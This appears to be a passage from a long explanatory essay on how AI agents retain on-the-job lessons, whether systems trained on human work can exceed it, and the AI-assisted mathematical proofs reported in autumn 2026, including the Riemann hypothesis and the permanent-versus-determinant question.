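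| Written notes | Yes | If the note states a general rule and the agent finds it | Yes, once someone spots the error | Yes, even to a different model |
| Retrieved records | Yes | Less, because they hold cases and not rules | Yes, by replacing the record | Yes |
| Test-time training | Usually only for the current text | Uncertain | No | Only to the same model |
| SEAL or self-distillation | Until later training overwrites it | Potentially the most | No, it needs more training | Only to the same model |
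| Nested Learning | By design, but untested over months | Uncertain | Uncertain | Only to the same model |

For most office rules, notes look like the best choice today. A manager can read a note about overtime, see that it is wrong and change it, but nobody can find the overtime rule among billions of weights. Weight changes help more with skills like video editing, where the lesson is hard to put into words.

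Notes are easy to correct once someone notices they are wrong, but agents are bad at spotting the errors. Halfway through the database task, Asawa and colleagues renamed tables and reformatted columns without warning. Systems often kept relying on early assumptions even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) uses the same kind of change to test whether agents correct notes that are no longer true. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites an experiment in which an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21 after the facts changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. An agent without memory has to look things up again, which can be safer than trusting an old note when the workplace changes.

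### When one agent's lesson reaches all the others

An AI agent's notes remain after its job ends, and a thousand other agents can read them the same day. People can't copy what they have learned. When an experienced clerk leaves, the replacement may need months to learn what the clerk knew, because much of it was never written down.

If 1,000 payroll agents share a memory and each meets one unfamiliar case a month, each can draw on 1,000 new cases after the first month. A person who met one a month would need 83 years to see as many. Patel similarly argued in 2025 that an AI able to learn on the job could combine what all its copies learned and so learn almost every job at once.

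Lessons can also pass between different models. Tablan and colleagues let each of two models read the notes the other had written. Compared with having no memory, Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22.4 percentage points and Sonnet 5's by 6.6. Both models were working on the same requests the notes came from, so the experiment doesn't show whether the notes help with new work.

Lessons stored in a model's weights are harder to pool than lessons stored in notes. A developer can easily copy one trained model a thousand times, but if the copies then learn separately, the developer has to merge a thousand different sets of changes without making the copies forget. Notes only need sorting, although two employers may have opposite rules, and neither may want its records in a shared memory.

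The advantage is therefore greatest for lessons that hold everywhere, such as how a new tax form works, and smallest for one office's unwritten habits. Mistakes spread just as fast. A clerk who misreads the new form underpays the staff of one company, but the same error in a shared note could affect every company whose agent reads it.

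## Can a system trained on human work produce something beyond it?

An AI that remembered every lesson from its job might still only rework what people have already done, a doubt that is older than the electronic computer. Systems that learned from human work have produced things that were not in their training data, and some have outperformed the people they learned from. It is less clear whether any has changed the rules of a field, partly because people disagree about what would count as such a change.

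### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

In the 1830s Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that he never finished. Ada Lovelace translated an account of it and, in her 1843 commentary, *Notes by the Translator*, warned readers not to exaggerate the engine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

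Ada Lovelace thought the Analytical Engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between notes in a form it could process. She also thought it could calculate results that nobody had worked out, as long as its users knew which operations to carry out. So she accepted that its output could be new, but she didn't think it could discover truths unless someone had given it a method.

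Turing (1950) considered two later versions of the objection. The first was that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't grow from what they were taught or from well-known general principles. The second was that a machine can never surprise us. He replied that machines often surprised him, and argued that people underrate the work of drawing out a fact's consequences because they assume that anyone who knows the fact sees them all immediately.

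Surprise alone is weak evidence of creativity, since the roll of a die can also be surprising. The point about consequences is stronger, because much of mathematics is working out what follows from accepted assumptions. Turing also pointed out that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer. If any digital computer can originate something, Babbage's engine could have done so, given enough storage, speed and a suitable program.

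### Boden's kinds of creativity

*Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are new and valuable. Boden's distinction between ideas new to their maker and ideas new to the world applies to machines too. For example, the BACON family of programs found Kepler's third law of planetary motion in old data, which was new to the programs but had been known for centuries.

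Boden also distinguishes three ways of arriving at a new idea:

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Combinational | Familiar ideas come together in an unfamiliar way | William Harvey described the heart as a pump |
| Exploratory | Someone finds new possibilities within the accepted rules of a field | Chemists worked out new compounds built on the benzene ring |
| Transformational | Someone changes a rule, so that ideas become possible that were not before | Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene is a ring, when chemists took organic molecules to be open strings of carbon atoms |

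In 2009 Boden thought combination was the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for AI. Any program can pair sleep with knitting, but to see why Shakespeare's sleep that "knits up the ravelled sleeve of care" is apt, it would need to know about mending, worry and tiredness. Language models have since absorbed a great deal of such knowledge. *AI Virtue* (2026) predicts that generative AI will take over jobs devoted to combining ideas, that people and AI will share exploration, and that the highest rewards will go to people who can transform a field, which many still think is beyond AI. Boden noted that even highly creative professionals spend most of their time exploring.

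### The argument from approximation

Lovelace's engine needed explicit orders, whereas a language model learns from examples, so the modern doubt concerns what the examples teach it. In pretraining, the algorithm adjusts the weights to minimise

loss = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Here xₜ is the next word fragment in a human text, and p is the probability the model gave it after reading the fragments before it. Suppose people complete "The cat sat on the" with "mat" 60 per cent of the time, "sofa" 30 per cent and "roof" 10 per cent. A model that assigns those probabilities has an average loss of 0.90 on the final word, which is the lowest possible. A model that gives "mat" 98 per cent and the others 1 per cent each has a loss of 1.85. If the first model moved some probability to a brilliant ending that nobody had written, its loss would rise. Pretraining therefore penalises a model for writing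 differently from people, even when it writes better.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this. Suppose several experts contribute equally to the training data, and the model learns the mixture of their answers perfectly. If it then answers at random from that mixture,

model's average score = average of the experts' scores ≤ best expert's score.

In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) extend the argument to agents. An agent may plan, run programs and write new tools, but at each step it acts by predicting a likely continuation of the text so far. Because a model of human language also writes the new tools, Franceschelli and Musolesi think an agent will fill gaps in what people do rather than transform it.

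David Cropley of the University of South Australia argues in *The Cat Sat on the xxx?* that the way language models produce text sets a fixed upper limit on their creativity, at about the boundary between everyday and professional work. The university's announcement, UniSA (2025), quotes him as saying that expert-level creativity would need a new architecture that can generate ideas "not tied to past statistical patterns".

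A simple way to derive such a ceiling is to treat a word's probability p as its effectiveness and 1 − p as its novelty. Their product, p(1 − p), cannot exceed 0.25. But probability is a poor measure of the effectiveness of a whole piece of work. A proof made up of 1,000 word fragments, each with a probability of 90 per cent, has a total probability of about 1 in 10⁴⁶, yet a correct proof is completely effective.

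### What the training objective does not imply

Training on human work doesn't necessarily limit a model to copying it. The training objective rewards the model for learning how likely different texts are, including texts nobody has written yet. A model that matched human writing perfectly would occasionally produce an excellent new idea, about as often as people do.

Predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, makes this point in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* with lists of prime numbers and their products. Someone who writes "8,633 = 89 × 97" can choose the two primes first and multiply them. A model that has read only "8,633 =" must find the factors to predict the rest. Training a model to predict text therefore rewards some abilities that the writers didn't need, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will acquire them, and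 the model will fail to find the factors if the primes are large enough.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) shows why it is inexact to object that a model only interpolates, or fills in points between its examples. To lie between the training examples, a new case must at least fall within their range on every feature. With 1,000 random examples, the chance of that is 99.8 per cent for one feature, but about two in a billion for 10,000 independent features. Real features are related to one another, so the true chance is higher, but tests on standard image collections showed the same rapid decline as the number of features grew.

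The objective also applies only to pretraining. Developers can then use the model differently from how they trained it, or train it further towards another goal.

### New images from old pieces

Diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, learn to remove noise that developers add to pictures during training. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it bit by bit. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains that a model that learned this perfectly could only reproduce its training images, so any originality must come from failing to reach the training objective.

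They traced the failure to two constraints in convolutional networks, an older design for processing images. Each part of the network processes only a small patch of the picture at a time, with little information about where that patch is. Different parts of the noise can therefore turn into patches from different training images, in new positions.

In the simplest example, the training set contains one all-black image and one all-white image, and each pixel depends on the 3-by-3 square around it. The process can end in any black-and-white picture in which every pixel matches the majority of its square. Vertical stripes two pixels wide meet this condition, but a lone black dot on white does not. A grid 32 pixels wide has 16 pairs of columns, each of which can be black or white, so two training images can produce 2¹⁶ = 65,536 pictures, not counting other patterns.

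Kamb and Ganguli used the theory to predict the individual pictures that trained networks would make from a given sample of noise. For one type of network, their predictions had a median r² of 0.94 on handwritten digits and 0.90 on small photographs, where 1 would be a perfect match. The theory also predicted mistakes such as trousers with three legs, which occur because the patches used in the last steps are too small to keep the number of legs consistent across distant parts of the picture.

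This shows that a system trained to approximate its data can produce more than copies of it. But every local piece still comes from a training image, so the novelty is combinational. The theory fits less well when a network has attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of an input affect each other. Language models rely heavily on attention, so they may recombine their material in other ways.

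### A chess model better than its teachers

Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on the moves and results of online chess games, written as text, without the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, and another from players rated up to 1300. Both reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent would normally score about 95 per cent against them, so the first model was far better than anyone it had learned from.

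The improvement came from a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely answers. Suppose 40 of 100 weak players find the best move in a position, and the other 60 split evenly between six bad moves. A model that has learned these shares gives the best move a probability of 40 per cent and each bad move 10 per cent. Setting the temperature to τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

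| Temperature | Chance of the best move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 98% |

At a temperature near zero, the model always plays the most common move, as if the players had voted. The proof that a model can't beat its best expert doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the model picks at random from the mixture of the experts' answers. The vote can be better than any single player because the players make different mistakes.

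When players make the same mistake, voting preserves it. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the stronger players' games and suspect that this is why. They also say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond those of human experts.

A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), separates this error removal from two other ways a model can surpass the sources of its data. It can select the right expert for each question, or combine the experts' knowledge to answer questions that none of them could. A model that learned from a tax adviser and a payroll clerk might ignore their mistakes, use the adviser's knowledge for tax questions, and work out how a new tax rule affects overtime pay when neither had considered it.

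### Learning without human examples

AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, first learned to predict the moves of human Go players and then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to many experts but turned out to be very strong. AlphaGo's model of human play put the chance of a person choosing that move at about 1 in 10,000, so a system that only imitated human players would almost never have made it. AlphaGo chose the move because it looked ahead and estimated that the move would probably lead to a win.

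AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, did without human games altogether. It started with the rules of chess, shogi or Go and a network with random weights. For each position, the network gave a probability to every move and a prediction of who would win. A search then used both to explore possible continuations, and usually found better moves than the network's first choice. After each game, the training algorithm adjusted the weights to reduce

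(result − predicted result)² − Σ (share of the search spent on a move) × log(network's probability for that move).

The second part of AlphaZero's loss has the same form as a language model's loss, so AlphaZero also learned by approximation. But it approximated its own play, improved by search, instead of human play. As the network got better, the search did too, which gave the network a better target to learn from. Zhang and colleagues note that AlphaZero far surpassed Stockfish, until then a world-champion chess program.

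The limit in the argument from approximation therefore comes from what a system approximates, not from approximation itself. Franceschelli and Musolesi make an exception for models that further training has pushed away from the human pattern, and reinforcement learning can do that. AlphaZero could play millions of games with exact rules and a clear winner. Language models can practise in a similar way on mathematics and programs that a verifier can check, but only if some attempts succeed, as the Manufactoria puzzles showed. But a human resources manager can't replay a difficult conversation a million times to find out which opening works best.

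### Search guided by a verifier

Even a model that rarely has a good idea can be useful if something reliably identifies it. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, combines a frozen language model with an evaluator, a program that scores candidate solutions:

1. People define the problem and write the evaluator.
2. The language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes a new one.
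3. The evaluator runs the new program, discards it if the result is invalid, and otherwise scores it.
4. Good programs go into a store, from which the system chooses examples for the next round.

One of the problems FunSearch worked on was the cap set problem, which resembles the card game Set. The game has 81 cards, each with four features that can take three values. Players look for three cards that are either all the same or all different on every feature. At most 20 cards can lie on the table without containing such a trio. A version with eight features would have 6,561 cards. The largest known collection without a trio in that version had 496 cards until FunSearch found one with 512.

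AlphaEvolve, a 2025 successor to FunSearch, could edit larger programs. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers using 48 separate multiplications. The textbook method takes 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2-by-2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it at two levels handles the larger grids with 7 × 7 = 49.

Each result beat the best known human answer to its problem, although the models had learned from human text. The pass@k tests showed that a model that rarely succeeds may still succeed at least once in many attempts, and here the evaluator picks out the successes. The store of good programs improves the odds further by giving the model better starting points.

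The model's typical output is therefore a misleading guide to what the whole system can do. But without an evaluator, someone would have to read every attempt, so this way of producing something new mainly suits work that a program can score.

### Is searching a space different from changing it?

A critic can accept all these results and still say that the systems only explored. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classifies AlphaGo's move 37 as exploratory because it followed the rules of Go, and gives relativity and non-Euclidean geometry as examples of transformation. The BACON programs found laws in data, but people had programmed them to look for mathematical relationships. Boden reports the criticism that the real breakthrough was asking whether mathematics could describe the physical world.

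Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, describes the difference more precisely. Suppose you know the temperature at several towns along a straight road. Estimating it between two towns is interpolation, and estimating it beyond the last town is extrapolation. Estimating it in a field beside the road is what Ord calls hyperpolation, because the field lies off the line that contains all the data. Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that transformation requires hyperpolation, and that agents only interpolate and extrapolate. In one case they discuss, GPT-5.2 simplified a series of expressions in theoretical physics and spotted a general formula behind them. They regard the formula as new, but as an extension of a pattern.

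One reply is that a system can also search through possible rules. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) has a language model first propose changes to a problem's assumptions and then look for solutions under the new ones, while the essential requirements stay fixed. A supermarket, for example, must make sure that customers pay, but they don't have to pay at a till. Boden cites a similar argument that transformation is just exploration at a higher level. She maintains that the two differ, because only transformation changes any of the original rules, but she also says that a program can include rules for changing its own rules.

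A program can change its own rules more easily than it can change them well. Boden describes a graphics program by Karl Sims that could insert one image-making program into another. It produced images radically different from their predecessors, but it couldn't sustain a style, because the next change might ruin whatever an artist had begun to like. Kekulé's change, by contrast, was valuable because chemists could spend years building on it.

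Developers could try to settle part of this dispute by training a model only on chemistry published before Kekulé's 1865 proposal and seeing whether it suggested a ring. There might be too little text from that period to train a good model, so a failure would be hard to interpret. Franceschelli and Musolesi think testing for transformational creativity may be impossible in general and that people may recognise it only when agents produce something like a new programming paradigm. They wrote in April 2026, and AI proved several famous theorems later that year.

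Other parts of the dispute depend on the definition of creativity. Boden concedes that there is no sharp line between exploring and transforming, because even a trivial rule change allows something that was impossible before. *Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) argues that her categories also make it easy to describe whatever AI does as sophisticated search, and therefore as not really creative. If critics describe every success this way, no result could change their minds.

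### People supply the measure of success

In all the searches described above, people decided what counted as good. They defined a win in Go and wrote FunSearch's evaluator. In Sims's system, a person chose which images would produce the next generation. One could argue that the creativity therefore belongs to whoever chose the measure.

A system can be given a measure of success without being given the solution. Boden describes a team at the University of Sussex that used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search worked on physical hardware and ended with a primitive radio receiver, which the researchers had not thought of. The receiver picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor, and its behaviour even depended on a soldering iron that someone had left plugged in.

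Human creators depend on other people's standards too. Boden makes value part of the definition of creativity, and society decides what is valuable. When Ignaz Semmelweis said that doctors could prevent deadly infections by washing their hands, his colleagues rejected him. Relying on outside judgement therefore doesn't separate machines from people. It is more useful to ask whether a system can choose a worthwhile goal when nobody has given it one. Researchers could test this by asking experts to compare problems chosen by AI and by people, without telling them which are which.

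### Does creativity need intention or experience?

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing answered that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. He suggested questioning the machine about its poem instead. If asked why it wrote "a summer's day" and not "a spring day", it might reply that "a spring day" would not scan. Good answers would be evidence that it understood the poem, but would not settle whether it felt anything.

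Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish two senses of creativity. In the functionalist sense, only the product matters, so even nature is creative when it makes a beautiful shell. In the ontological sense, the maker and the process matter too. They think AI agents have made some progress in this second sense, since an agent can now evaluate its own attempts and respond to its surroundings. But they argue that agents still lack interest in a task for its own sake, intentions of their own, and learning that lets each experience shape the next.

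We can't tell from a product whether its maker felt anything, so outputs can't settle whether AI is creative in the ontological sense. Boden considers whether computers could "really" be creative a philosophical question that can't currently be answered. A client buying a logo doesn't need the answer, but a collector who values a painting as the expression of someone's life may care a great deal.

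Intention and experience may still affect the product, which researchers can study. Franceschelli and Musolesi cite research in which people were more creative when they were interested in a task for its own sake, and when they were solving problems they had discovered themselves. They also report that language models' most original output depends strongly on original prompts, and that vague requests tend to produce generic work. If the originality comes from the person writing the prompt, an employer who replaces that person loses it.

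## Have AI systems made discoveries of their own?

In autumn 2026, AI systems proved several theorems that mathematicians had pursued for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody had published these proofs, so the systems can't have copied them from their training data. The originality of the ideas is harder to judge, partly because some of the proofs are nearly unreadable. Most of the evidence of AI discoveries comes from mathematics and software, where computers can check a result quickly.

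### The main results of autumn 2026

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors in less than a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had received about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it made progress on roughly 9 per cent. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

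Nine per cent is a better result than it sounds, because specialists had failed to answer these questions. Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. The table lists one result from that release and four that followed in November and December.

| Question | Origin | Answer | AI's part | Who or what checked it |
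|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are five colours enough for the plane? | Edward Nelson, 1950 | No | OpenAI's model wrote the proof | The proof checker Lean |
| Do the primes stay as close to their expected number as Riemann thought? | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | Yes | Claude worked with a mathematician | The Lean and Mathlib communities |
| Is the permanent harder to compute than the determinant? | Leslie Valiant, late 1970s | Yes | Anthropic's and OpenAI's models each produced a proof | Lean |
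| Can a method without randomness find the cheapest network in linear time? | Work going back to Otakar Borůvka, 1926 | Yes | GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas | The paper's three human authors |
| Does every bounded operator have an invariant subspace? | Operator theorists, mid-20th century | No | An internal Claude model found a counterexample | Anthropic's researchers and proof checkers |

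### The Riemann hypothesis

A standard formula estimates how many prime numbers there are up to any number x. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the estimate is only 38,263 too high. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is a million when x is a trillion. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Riemann discovered a close connection between the primes and what mathematicians now call the zeta function. His hypothesis is a claim about where that function can equal zero.

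Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. He had guided Claude over several months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from single prompts, according to coverage summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Alpöge had Claude start in an easier area of mathematics, then moved on to one where he thought it might be possible to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). Alpöge's choices contributed to the discovery, so it was a joint one.

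He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, volunteers certified it in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code compiled, that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis and not an easier one, and that several independent checkers accepted it. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

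### Permanents and determinants

Valiant's question compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, or matrix. For a matrix with the rows (a, b) and (c, d),

determinant = ad − bc,

permanent = ad + bc.

For a 20-by-20 matrix, the formulas for the determinant and the permanent each have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The minus signs in the determinant's formula allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps, but nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent. Valiant conjectured that if a calculation of the permanent uses only additions and multiplications, the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of n, the number of rows.

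On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof that an n-by-n permanent needs at least

2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

steps for some positive constant c, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains. A fixed power such as n³ equals 2^(3 log n), with logarithms in base 2. Since (log n)^(4/3) is log n multiplied by (log n)^(1/3), which grows without limit, the bound eventually exceeds n³, n¹⁰⁰ and every other fixed power. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, far more than either bound, so the exact difficulty remains unknown.

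### The cheapest network

Suppose a company wants to connect four offices, A, B, C and D, by cable. The possible links cost 1 (A to B), 2 (B to C), 3 (A to C), 4 (C to D) and 5 (B to D). A textbook method adds links in order of cost, starting with the cheapest, and skips any that would join offices already connected. Here it adds A–B and B–C, skips A–C and adds C–D, for a total of 7. Mathematicians call the result a minimum spanning tree.

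Sorting the prices of a million links takes roughly 20 million comparisons. A linear-time method would take time proportional to the number of links. Researchers already had a linear-time method that makes random choices, but not one that works without them. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) cites Borůvka's 1926 paper and a method that Bernard Chazelle published in 2000. Chazelle's method missed linear time only by a factor that is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist.

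Khanna, Putterman and Song removed that last factor in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). Aaronson quotes them as writing that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then verified the argument and made it simpler and clearer. The new method is unlikely to save a cable company money, but specialists had wanted to know for decades whether such an algorithm could exist. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the problem.

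### A counterexample in five pages

According to a December 2026 account by Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal Anthropic model found the argument in a five-page paper on the invariant subspace problem, which the company posted on 2 December. The problem concerns bounded linear operators, which are well-behaved transformations, on a standard kind of space with infinitely many dimensions. It asks whether every such operator maps some smaller part of the space, other than the zero point alone, into itself, much as a turning globe leaves its axis in place. The paper constructs an operator for which no such part exists. According to the same account, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

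### Where the new idea lay in the colouring proof

The colouring result shows how a model can depart from the approach people expected. The problem is to colour every point of a plane with as few colours as possible, so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour.

Three colours are not enough. If two equilateral triangles with sides of length 1 share an edge, the corners of each must use all three colours, so the two outer corners have the same colour. Those corners are √3 apart, and any two points at that distance must match for the same reason. Every point on a circle of radius √3 must therefore match the colour of its centre. But some points on that circle are one unit apart, and the rule requires them to have different colours.

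Seven colours are enough to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. In 2018, Aubrey de Grey showed that four are not enough by finding a set of 1,581 points that needs five. The natural next step was to search for a set that needs six. In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, Gasarch (2026) assumed that OpenAI's model had done this, but found that he was wrong.

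The model instead used measurable colourings, in which the points of each colour have a well-defined area. This lets mathematicians calculate with averages, such as the share of the plane that is red. Kenneth Falconer had proved decades earlier that a measurable colouring needs at least five colours. Other colourings scatter their colours so wildly that the red points, for example, have no well-defined area, and Falconer's result doesn't cover them.

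OpenAI's proof gets around this in two steps:

1. If any valid colouring with five colours exists, however wild, then so does a weak kind of measurable colouring with five colours.
2. No such weak measurable colouring exists.

The plane therefore needs six or seven colours. Measurable colourings were an old idea, but using the weak kind to reach a conclusion about all colourings was new. In Boden's terms, the model explored an existing field. It also applied a tool from one part of the field to a problem in another, where people had been searching for ever larger sets of points.

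### Do the proofs contain new concepts?

OpenAI's October release included a proof of the unique games conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, gave one of the strongest descriptions of novelty, though she did not mean it as a compliment. In messages published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she wrote that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, and called it "alien craziness". She also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI's help, and suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

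Opinions on the permanent proofs are more favourable. Lowengrub (2026), who had thought about the problem in graduate school, found "beautiful ideas" in them. His *Understanding the VP ≠ VNP Proof* shows that the result follows from a simple statement about cutting networks into balanced parts, although proving it takes new techniques that link algebra to ordinary geometry. Aaronson's first impression was that both proofs end with diagonalisation, "the oldest trick in the book", which constructs something that differs from every item on a list. These opinions are compatible, because a familiar strategy can depend on a new technique. Neither proof used Geometric Complexity Theory, a programme developed for this kind of question.

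The Riemann proof is the hardest to judge. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had said in March that the problem would probably require a new type of mathematics or a link between areas not yet connected (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). After a very early look at the proof, he wrote that it appears to use the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory (Tao, 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). That sounds as if the proof combines existing ideas on an enormous scale, but it could also contain a new concept. Alpöge's attempt at a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change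 Everything*).

A checked proof shows that a theorem is true, but transformational creativity also depends on what other people can do with the ideas, as with Kekulé's ring. The best candidate so far for this kind of creativity may be the geometry in the proofs about the permanent, because it already works on more than one problem. Lowengrub reports that a companion paper used it to find the exact limit on how fast anyone can multiply large matrices.

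AI has also overturned a long-standing assumption. Under the exponential-time hypothesis, a basic logic puzzle with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps to solve, for some fixed positive c. Researchers had used the hypothesis since 1999 to show that many other problems were hard. In October, OpenAI released a proof that it is false, and Anthropic followed with its own. Within days, two computer scientists had posted simpler proofs, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A model that could only repeat the prevailing view would have been unlikely to refute the hypothesis.

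### Results that depended on human methods

In other cases, people had supplied the central method before AI helped to extend it. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. In September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster made extensive use of AI to prove blowup for several fluid equations with a smooth outside force. In a post on 8 September, Tao (2026) explained that their proof extended an approach by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which repeatedly adds small, rapid ripples to a flow that the larger movements then amplify. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already used it to handle similar equations, but only with a rougher force.

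Alpöge and Buckmaster's later proof for Navier–Stokes without an outside force also followed one of the routes experts expected, according to Tao. They computed an approximate solution and then proved that an exact one exists. The search for elliptic curves of high rank is another example. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how plentiful its fractional solutions are. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted searches had raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

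Mathematicians build on each other's methods too, so an AI system that does the same doesn't necessarily lack originality. But these cases show that readers may learn little about who had the main idea from a headline about an AI discovery.

Tao also worries about what a field loses when AI answers its questions. Solving the Navier–Stokes problem would have little direct practical use, because engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids well. Tao (2026) warned on 3 September that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. If people learn nothing from a proof, they miss the methods they might have developed while looking for it.

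### Are discoveries becoming more frequent?

Famous results can give a false impression of the overall pace of discovery. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) collects counts of discoveries over time, whether or not AI contributed. The clearest rise was in discoveries of software security flaws. The last column below assumes that each 2026 rate continues for the whole year.

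| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Annual rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

AI had found at least 18 of the 39 OpenSSL flaws, but only 1.3 per cent of Microsoft's showed any sign of AI involvement. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used rose much more slowly, perhaps because many of the new finds matter less or because attackers haven't used them yet.

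METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, though this was hard to measure. Monthly submissions in combinatorics to arXiv, an online archive of research papers, rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but a paper isn't necessarily a discovery. Three problems from well-known lists had been solved with AI's help in 2026.

The seven series on optimisation showed no clear acceleration. They included the chess program Stockfish, which kept improving at about its usual rate, and the time needed to train a small language model. METR found this puzzling because AI companies had announced many such improvements. Its possible explanations include secrecy, differences in spending on AI between fields, and tasks that suit AI less well.

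One of the seven series changed soon afterwards. It tracks the exponent ω, which describes how the work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices grows with n. At an exponent of 3, doubling n makes the work eight times as large. Six improvements between 2010 and 2024 lowered the record by a total of 0.0024. The record stood at 2.371177 after a small improvement by a Google DeepMind system in August, according to Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026). In October, OpenAI's model lowered it to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large as those six improvements combined. METR's conclusion about this series was out of date within two months, though the other six series may not have changed.

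### Sciences where checking takes longer

None of METR's series covers discoveries in chemistry, biology or physics. METR notes that scientists in these fields usually judge each other's work by its quality, which no single number captures. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, looked at papers on arXiv, which also covers physics. Judging by the number of figures, tables and theorems, papers up to June did not seem to contain more results than before. These counts are crude measures because they don't reflect how important each result is. Brand's data also predate the autumn's results.

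AI has contributed to science outside mathematics. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It learned from shapes that laboratories had measured over decades, and researchers could test its predictions against new measurements. In theoretical physics, people could also check GPT-5.2's general formula by calculation.

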